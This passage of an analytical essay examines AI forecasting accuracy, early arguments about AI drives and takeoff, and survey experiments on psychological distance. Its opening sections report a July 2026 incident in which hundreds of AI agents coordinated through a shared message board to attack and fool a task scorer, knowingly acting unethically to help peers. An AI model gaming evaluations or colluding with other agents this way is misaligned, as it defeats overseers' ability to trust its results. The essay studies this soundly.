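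The incident does not establish the strong claim. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of them. Most of the others may never have found the board. Among 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their behaviour seems to have depended heavily on having an impossible task, a way to cheat and contact with other agents.

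The incident also does not show that Omohundro was right about how the drives would arise. Nobody saw the agents rewrite themselves into consistent maximisers. The agents may have learned to chase scores because their training rewarded success, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training. The researchers also relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the records, and they could not question the main model involved. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report.

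The Decoder adds that Anthropic had reported similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. In 2018, a research project at Utrecht University published a blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, which described a news article on the dangers of AI as misguided. By 2026, "fantasies" was no longer a fair word for the weak claim, though it may still fit the idea of a chess program that turns against its owners once it is intelligent enough.

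### What an AI would understand

In his December 2008 summary, Yudkowsky wrote that English sentences like "make people happy" cannot describe the values of a safe AI. Critics have since taken such remarks as a prediction that advanced AI would not understand what people mean. His defenders answer that he meant the goals programmers give a machine, and that a machine could understand people perfectly without caring what they wanted. Bostrom makes this distinction clearly in *Superintelligence*, where an AI with the goal of making people happy may know that its makers would hate its methods.

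The agents in July 2026 fit Bostrom's description. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would be useful and wanted to help their peers. The agents understood their instructions, so it was wrong to expect that comprehension would be the main obstacle or that an AI would do as people wished once it understood them.

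Yudkowsky's sentence still looks too strong, even on his defenders' reading. A language model has learned from so much human writing that a short phrase can call up much of what people mean by it. Anthropic's experiments with documents about Claude's intended behaviour suggest that prose can also influence what a model does. But Yudkowsky's claim in the same summary that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has the right values has held up well in those experiments, where better test scores did not always carry over to broader audits.

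### A sudden, local takeoff

*Hard Takeoff* explains the case for a sudden jump by comparing two ways of holding a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same amount every year, so total gains after time t are y = mt. An investor who reinvests it earns interest on a growing sum, so dy/dt = my, and the sum grows exponentially. People have improved technology for centuries without improving their own brains much, which is like spending the interest. An AI that improved its own ability to do AI research would be reinvesting. Yudkowsky argued that such a loop would either run out of improvements quickly or explode, and that it would continue at a pace humans could follow only under an unlikely balance.

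A commenter pointed out that nothing in the equation makes such a pace unlikely, because m can have any value. If m is 0.35 a year, ability doubles about every two years, and if m is 250, it doubles about every day. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a slow takeoff after admitting that he could not calculate the speed. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales are a small part of the possible range, just as temperatures humans can live in are rare in the universe. The same commenter answered that an AI's progress would at first be tied to human timescales, because humans would build it, improve it for years and supply its parts.

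Events have gone more as the commenter expected, at least up to late 2026. Several companies improved their models through years of successive releases, and no system suddenly pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, printed with the posts, makes this outcome harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view. According to Sotala, Yudkowsky expected AI to make a discontinuous jump once it understood its own workings well enough to write its own code and rewrite a major AI textbook. His analysis also seemed to rule out programmers smoothly improving an AI from roughly human to mildly superhuman ability. Today's models can write the code and draft the textbook, but there has been no single jump. One reason is that a model's abilities come mostly from its coefficients, which are much harder to understand and improve than a program written by hand.

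Another part of Sotala's summary shows that an argument about feedback can still be right when the feedback is weak. Suppose an AI makes one part of the research process 50% more productive. If that part accounts for 5% of the results, the whole improves by 2.5%, and if it accounts for half, the whole improves by 25%. Each improvement therefore contributes more to the next as AI takes over more of the research. METR found in November 2026 that the relevant abilities were growing fast, so the calm early years are weak evidence of what will happen once AI does most of the work.

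Yudkowsky later made the prediction even harder to check. In 2021 he said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at 5% a year until everybody suddenly "falls over dead in 3 seconds". People who expect no catastrophe also predict ordinary years, so such years are not evidence for or against his view.

Yudkowsky's expectations about how people would build AI fared worse. He thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, which in turn depended mostly on deep insights. His example was Bayes nets, diagrams that represent causes and their probabilities. He was right that learning would matter more than storing facts entered by hand. But, as he later admitted to Ngo, he did not foresee how much progress would come from larger networks and more hardware. Better designs mattered partly because they made this growth possible.

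### What the sceptics expected

Hanson's main objection in 2008 was that a small team could not improve its own tools fast enough to outrun everyone else. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build tools that would improve human thinking. Engelbart's ideas became important, but his team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these insights come from a large community. His view fits the AI industry quite well, because companies constantly build on one another's work.

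Hanson wrongly thought that engineers would more likely succeed first with whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it as software. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Armstrong and colleagues had also questioned the growth model behind his forecast, by asking whether its pattern would have survived small changes in history. A pattern that depends on historical accidents is a poor guide to the next revolution. The industrial revolution, for instance, might have come much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves.

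In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that the current boom did not look different from earlier ones, which had also produced demonstrations that amazed people. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a large step, but thought it no larger than others in the previous seventy years. He said he would reconsider if he saw big single innovations that made a system perform much better. Large language models are a good candidate for such an innovation, because one general training method now produces systems that can do work that used to need many separate programs. Hanson could reply that this took countless small improvements in chips, data and training, which would fit his account of innovation. His conclusion that the boom was nothing special would still not hold, even if small improvements produced it.

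Hanson also expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late to act, and the July break-in was such a sign. But he thought it was too early to build a research field, and compared doing so to founding one in the year 1000 to study nuclear war. Ng's joke about Mars also assumes that the danger is very far away. Waiting would have been sensible if they had been right about the distance, but seven years after Hanson's interview, investigators needed people who already knew how to study misbehaving agents.

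LeCun's claim concerned something much closer. In January 2022 he described pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows the object will move too, but he believed that no text explains this, so even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

Yudkowsky also told Ngo in 2021 that he was not convinced that making GPT-3 vastly bigger would produce human-level ability. He expected systems without general intelligence to remain worse at science than people of quite modest intelligence. By 2026 language models were far better at research than such people. Either his expectation about science was wrong, or the models have general intelligence and gained it by a route close to the one he doubted, though developers also used a good deal of reinforcement learning.

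### Whether the predicted distortions appear

Both sides were overconfident. Omohundro wrote "almost every" and Yudkowsky wrote "cannot", but LeCun's "never" was just as strong and was proved wrong much sooner. Experts have also been badly wrong about the very near future. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference on artificial intelligence predicted that a selected group of scientists would make a significant advance in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues found this prediction wildly inaccurate, although by every reasonable standard it should have been more reliable than the criticisms of Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to AI who turned out to be largely right.

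The short-range claims in the table therefore look no better than the long-range ones. But this comparison is unfair, because LeCun's claim could be proved wrong within a year, while a takeoff prediction with no date could always still come true. A better comparison is between one person's confidence at short range and at long range. When Ngo asked what percentage of people would win the textbook contest with GPT-3, Yudkowsky typed a shrug, but in the same series of conversations he described in one sentence how the world would end. Hanson's theory predicts this pattern. But it can also be reasonable to be surer of the outcome than of the path to it, as when someone expects a grandmaster to beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves.

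Neglect of feasibility is easiest to see in the takeoff argument. The commenter luzr complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to sit in a cellar and think until it had a theory of everything, when it would have to test its ideas, some of them with equipment like a particle collider. The 2008 argument also barely covered the enormous computing bills that tied later systems to large companies. Hanson's scenario was equally distant, but he considered how cheap a copied brain would have to be before companies started selling it, and how long regulators might take to approve it. Distance therefore did not stop him from working through practical details, though he was still wrong about which technology would come first.

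Omohundro's robot and Yudkowsky's takeoff both involve a single adversary. Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it. In an essay on the charge, Carlsmith agrees that fear of difference can go badly wrong, but answers that some kinds of difference deserve fear, and that Hanson too quickly infers that AIs trained to fit into the economy will have humanlike values. A reader of the essay stressed another part of Hanson's complaint, that people who worry about AI assume AIs would unite against humans. Smart people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group.

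In July 2026 hundreds of agents did unite, across more than one model and many tasks. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed the work on. They helped each other partly because they saw each other as peers, which no one would have expected from the comparison with smart people. Still, they all wanted to fool the same scorer. They sometimes conflicted, and the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Early writers were right that AIs might cooperate against people's wishes, but nothing in this case suggests that all AIs form one side.

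Early writers probably overestimated how strange AI would seem. When one AI agent discovered other agents, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The agents also invented rules for putting work on hold and vetoing plans, and some recruited others and pressed them to keep their promises. This behavior is much more like that of people in a poorly run organization than that of a hypothetical paperclip maximizer. However, a model that learned from human writing will sound human, so its style is poor evidence of how it would behave with much more power.

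### Hedgehogs and foxes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock offers another explanation for overconfidence, which does not require psychological distance. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported on 284 experts who made tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics. He used Isaiah Berlin's terms to distinguish hedgehogs, who explain as much as they can with a single theory, from foxes, who combine several ideas and doubt all of them. The foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

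Several of the people in the table reason like hedgehogs, relying on one big idea. Yudkowsky relied on a theory of optimisation and Hanson on the economics of growth, and neither theory led them to expect that large neural networks would come first. LeCun's theory about what text leaves out failed on a question about current technology. If relying on one idea causes overconfidence, these people should be overconfident about near and distant subjects alike, but if distance causes it, foxes, who draw on many ideas, should also become overconfident when they look far ahead.

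Tetlock's results suggest the two might combine. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields, perhaps because they knew enough to build an elaborate story and had to wait years for anything to contradict it. But his long-range questions mostly covered no more than about a decade, and they concerned familiar things such as governments and economies.

The table cannot separate these explanations, because fame influenced which claims went into it. Tetlock found that experts who were often in the media forecast worse than less prominent colleagues, and a single bold idea is easier to report than a list of qualifications. Any collection of famous AI predictions will therefore probably contain too many hedgehogs. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving Tetlock's questionnaire on thinking style to both well-known and obscure AI experts, then scoring their forecasts for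 one year and ten years ahead.

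## Forecasts of AI timelines and of catastrophe

If psychological distance distorts judgement about AI, it should affect people's forecasts, such as the year they expect human-level AI or the probability they assign to human extinction. Researchers have collected thousands of these forecasts, and enough time has passed to check some of the short-range ones against what happened.

### Always twenty years away

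In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested two long-standing suspicions about AI forecasters on a collection of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. The first is that forecasters tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for them to be proved wrong during their careers. The second, which some call the Maes-Garreau law, is that they tend to predict AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range.

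The predictions do not fit the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) put AI within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection with 65 predictions, gives a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If the law held, older forecasters would have predicted much shorter waits.

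The evidence better supported the suspicion that people tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala classified 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of them (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

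Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used recorded how people reached their predictions, and several forecasters, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then recounted by occupation, this time looking at predictions that AI was 10 to 25 years away. These made up 54% of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% of those by futurists and 27% of those by other AI researchers. For everyone else the share was 13%, and half of that group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. The groups were small, but people with a professional interest in AI seem more likely than others to predict it within 10 to 25 years.

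A cluster of forecasts putting AI about twenty years away isn't in itself a sign of bias, since the most common answer has to fall somewhere. It would be more suspicious if the predicted wait never shrank, with people in 1970 expecting AI in 1990 and people in 2010 expecting it in 2030. AI Impacts found that forecasters before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, but most of them wrote within twenty years of one another, so the wait had little time to shrink.

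Anonymous surveys show a different pattern. AI researchers expected to wait about 45 years in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022 the expected date moved by only one year, so the wait shrank about as fast as time passed, as it should when people have a date in mind and learn nothing surprising.

AI Impacts also found that public predictions tend to give dates very roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. People who volunteer a prediction often have something exciting to say, so a collection of published predictions will make experts seem to expect AI sooner than they do, regardless of how psychological distance affects their judgement.

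### Every task and every occupation

The largest of these surveys, conducted in October 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results alongside those of a smaller survey from 2022. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were asked to consider only what was feasible and to ignore jobs, such as jury service, where being human matters in itself.

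| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey of 352 researchers in which the gap had already appeared, so it is not an accident of one sample.

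Hanson's account of far mode may explain the difference. "Every task" is abstract and gives respondents no reason to think of obstacles. Those who started with occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They had probably just pictured the hardest case in detail when they gave their date for all occupations.

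But the same theory could have explained the opposite result. In construal level theory, a whole is more abstract than its parts, and an occupation is made up of tasks, so the question about occupations would be the abstract one. Its later date would then fit Wakslak and Trope's finding that abstract thinking makes events seem less likely. The theory doesn't determine which question is more abstract, so the gap is poor evidence for the theory.

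Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions that are unrelated to distance. One is the series of warm-up questions about particular occupations, which may matter because splitting an event into parts can change people's estimates even when the event is close. The other is that only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

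The assumption that science continues undisrupted probably can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Under that assumption, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. Suppose they gave a 20% chance for every occupation by that year. Even if a disruption would rule out automation completely, it would account for the difference only if researchers thought a disruption was 60% likely, since 0.4 × 50% = 20%. People may also think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks, because somebody has to decide which task to do next.

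A simpler change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents received future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task by each date. The rest received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years. The first group's answers implied that the probability would reach 50% after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. Both groups were judging the same event at the same distance, so much of the variation in long-range forecasts comes from how people have to express them.

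More concrete questions did not always produce better forecasts either. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how, three years after the survey, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems, in 88 hours. The respondents knew the technology well and had precise descriptions of the milestones, but were still far too pessimistic about mathematics.

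The surveys also offer some evidence against Carlsmith's claim that danger feels unreal until it is close. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years closer. If nearness makes danger feel real, researchers should have become more worried. But the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%, where it had been in 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Shorter timelines therefore need not bring greater fear, but the evidence against Carlsmith is weak because different people answered each time, and some may have found the new language models reassuring.

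### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts and works with Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought people with opposing views into discussion. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

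Participants forecast the chance of catastrophe and extinction by 2100, along with dozens of events whose outcomes would be known much sooner. Over four months they explained their reasoning, read one another's arguments and revised their forecasts. The organisers could not pay participants in 2100 for correctly forecasting extinction, so they experimented with bonuses for those who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

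The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Their estimates were proportionally closer for catastrophes, which include disasters that most people would survive, at 20% and 9%. In percentage points, they disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues quote figures of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, a ratio of about eight to one. The AI experts' median is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.49% to 10%.

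In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two sides. They say this would be less puzzling if participants, rather than weighing evidence impartially, sought evidence for what they already believed and felt freer to do so as the risk of an embarrassing score fell. In support, they found that people strongly convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. These people also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

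This is the best evidence so far that distance makes forecasts about AI more extreme, and it has the advantage of comparing the same people's short-range and long-range forecasts. But if researchers identify the convinced group by its views on extinction, the group will be extreme about extinction by definition and will look more ordinary on questions less closely tied to those views. The questions also differed in kind, since the short-range ones included test scores and energy prices, and the long-range ones included human extinction.

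Karger and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on construal level theory either. A forecast for 2100 is distant, but it's also true that nobody will ever hold the forecaster to account for it. Armstrong and Sotala made a similar point in 2012, when they listed feedback among the most important conditions for good expert judgment. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive get almost no feedback.

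The participants may have stuck to their views partly because of how the discussion worked. In comments under the institute's announcement, one participant described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that often took more than a week, by which time this participant had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted to arrange calls to explore the disagreements properly. A later, more structured exchange between AI optimists and pessimists is therefore a better guide to how far argument can change people's minds.

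The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to their knowledge. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another quoted the full report's finding that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A theory about machine intelligence wouldn't explain the higher estimates for nuclear war, so some of the disagreement probably comes from a general sense of how fragile the world is.

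In a related survey, American college graduates' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first read examples of unlikely events with their odds. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker in superforecasters and still make an enormous difference. A factor of eight between two groups is small compared with such an effect.

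### Who was right about the next three years

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
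|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are only weak evidence that the experts' fears about 2100 deserve more trust. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives a ratio of between two and four to one in the experts' favour. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than any one alone.

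The experts expected too much progress in climate technology. They forecast that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. On these questions, the experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

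Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than most individuals but did not beat the trend rule. Hanson had warned that people in far mode rely too heavily on trends, but over two or three years these participants would have been more accurate if they had relied on trends more.

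The institute then checked whether participants' short-range accuracy was related to their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores don't support either the worried or the unworried participants. This result would be expected if forecasting a test score and forecasting extinction require different knowledge. It also means that a good record over three years is of little help in judging whether someone's forecast for 2100 is too high or too low.

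Forecasters continued to underestimate AI over very short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that began on 20 April 2026. It asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The three groups' forecasts, made less than nine months ahead, were close to one another and probably all too low.

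### Accuracy over decades

Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 cannot show how accurate people are over decades. Much older forecasts can if they are precise, but most are not. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that vague wording often makes a forecast impossible to judge afterwards. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of forecasts over ten years or more to fill the gap, but found its results hard to learn from too.

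In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists for the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, deliberately chose events that develop slowly and rarely happen, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

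*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion piece, reports surprisingly good results. It gives the chance that a forecaster assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. Even the easiest border forecasts, over five years, scored only 0.86. The subject mattered more than the time horizon, and the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew with the horizon.

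Distant forecasts are therefore not always worthless. But these results provide little evidence about overconfidence, because the measure depends only on the order of the probabilities. A specialist who gives Pakistan a 90% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons and Portugal a 50% chance ranks them correctly, as does one who gives them 30% and 1%. The companion piece also suggests that most of the questions were easy, that the forecasters were unusually gifted, or both.

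Specialists could forecast nuclear proliferation because by 1988 several countries had built nuclear weapons and many more had not, which showed what a country needed and how long it took. There are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to estimate how often they survive. AI forecasts may be closest to the border forecasts, where specialists knew more than non-specialists but did no better.

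### Closer events and the same disagreement

In November 2026, two well-informed people gave very different dates for events that most researchers had once thought were decades away. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

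Patel gave two main reasons. The first was that METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of its own use of AI. The second was that AI had advanced in mathematics much faster than he expected. He thinks AI research should be even easier to automate than mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, which AI has not yet shown much ability to produce, but AI companies mainly want to know which methods improve training, and they can test each one.

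Two weeks later Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about computing power. Kokotajlo thinks AIs could improve themselves enormously by using a fixed supply of chips more efficiently. Erdil sees too little evidence that this self-improvement would go far before it stalled.

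Both men were reasoning about a machine that already had working predecessors. They could use the same models and read many of the same measurements, but they disagreed about how far a present trend would continue. Their estimates had not converged even though the event had come much closer. Direct experience doesn't settle the matter either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day objects that he sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel grants that today's models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job, but he doesn't think this will stop them from speeding up AI research.

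Patel's change of mind is easier to explain than the disagreement. Carlsmith's theory would apply if Patel had long expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems but became alarmed only when it did. But he says he was surprised, so he had new evidence. Many others revised their dates that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and adds that many sceptics remain.

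### More scattered, sometimes more extreme

Forecasts of distant events are more scattered when measured in years, partly because the same proportional disagreement produces a larger gap over a longer period. If one forecast is twice as long as another, they differ by one year when the shorter is one year and by twenty years when it is twenty. Ratios are therefore a fairer comparison. In the 2023 survey, changing how people answered doubled the forecast wait for AI that can do every task, from 17 years to 34. The forecast wait for AI that can do every occupation was 93 years, about four times the 24 years forecast for every task. In November 2026, Erdil's forecast of 14 years to full automation was at least three times as long as Patel's forecast wait for superintelligence.

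By this measure, the spread of estimates has not clearly narrowed as AI has come closer. The comparison is rough, since Patel and Erdil are only two people and were forecasting different events. Full automation includes physical work that a superintelligence might not take over at once, much as the survey respondents seemed to think that occupations involve more than tasks. Still, if experts disagreed because AI was distant, their estimates should have moved closer together by now.

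There is much less evidence that people are more confident about the distant future. Nobody has measured how well calibrated the same forecasters are on both short-range and long-range questions about AI. The surveyed researchers do not look especially confident, since 64% gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Hanson's description of people who treat a tendency as a law fits some famous authors better than it fits the field as a whole.

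The tournament provides some evidence of more extreme forecasts, but only among people already convinced of AI risk, and the lack of feedback explains this at least as well as psychological distance does. The tournament's next questions will close in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Because participants made forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050, researchers will eventually be able to compare each person's calibration at all three distances, although the outcomes of closely related questions about AI may still depend on one or two surprises.

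## Survey experiments on how near AI risk feels

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of distance because researchers randomly assign people to read either that a danger is near or that it is far off. Comparing forecasts cannot do this, since forecasters who disagree about AI also differ in many other ways. Most such experiments use members of the public, many of whom see the worst dangers as distant. About a third of the Swedes surveyed for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) expected uncontrollable superintelligent machines, and many respondents thought these were more than 20 years away.

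### The same danger in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to directly testing temporal distance for AI. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and that this AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

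The shorter timelines generally did not increase concern or support for any of these policies, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about unemployment than the group that didn't, but they wanted the same policies. Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). If danger feels unreal until it is close, 2026 should have worried people most. But the 2060 result doesn't show that distance increases worry, because the other two groups may have narrowly missed statistical significance.

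Menon and Zhang suggest, but did not test, that people may have found 2060 more believable. If so, the experiment varied credibility along with distance, and someone who did not believe the warning about 2026 would not have felt any closer to the danger. The sample was also too small to rule out a small effect. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.16 between two dates. It would probably have missed an effect of 0.08, which is what the multilab study found for the effect of time on abstraction.

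### Making a danger feel close

Giving people a date may be a weak way to make a danger feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a stronger method, though not for AI risk. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about how a future event might affect their own lives. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's daily life. For comparison, some people read a ready-made story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

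Writing the personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the ready-made one, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But support for the policies rose by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellites. The effect on attitudes to science funding was not significant when compared with unrelated writing. Attitudes changed by different amounts despite similar gains in closeness, which suggests that closeness alone doesn't determine what people support. The comparison isn't exact, because Ashkinaze and colleagues used different questions about attitudes in the second experiment and chose a topic they expected to be less polarising.

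Climate researchers have debated this for longer. People who feel that climate change is distant tend to do less about it, so campaigners have often recommended stressing local effects. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, in *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing*, warn that this correlation doesn't mean that making climate change feel closer will lead people to act. Calling climate change remote may itself be a form of denial, and people motivated to keep the problem distant may react against attempts to bring it closer. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage* also reports that correlational studies consistently link distance to less action while experiments give mixed results, though its own experiment in Germany found that distance made people less willing to take low-cost action.

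Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, argue that construal level theory implies that nearness changes what people base their decisions on, not that it makes them act. In two experiments, they gave people either a near or a distant account of climate change. Those who read the near account relied more on their fear when they judged the risk and decided what to support, while those who read the distant one relied more on how sceptical they were about climate change in general.

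The evidence for this is fairly thin. The first experiment had 80 psychology students, and its two texts differed only in whether three phrases referred to the UK or to the whole world. Brügger and colleagues also had the students sort 30 effects of climate change into categories. They expected those who read the UK text to use more categories, but found no significant difference. In the second experiment, they varied how much fear people felt, but the predicted pattern appeared only when they used the fear people reported instead.

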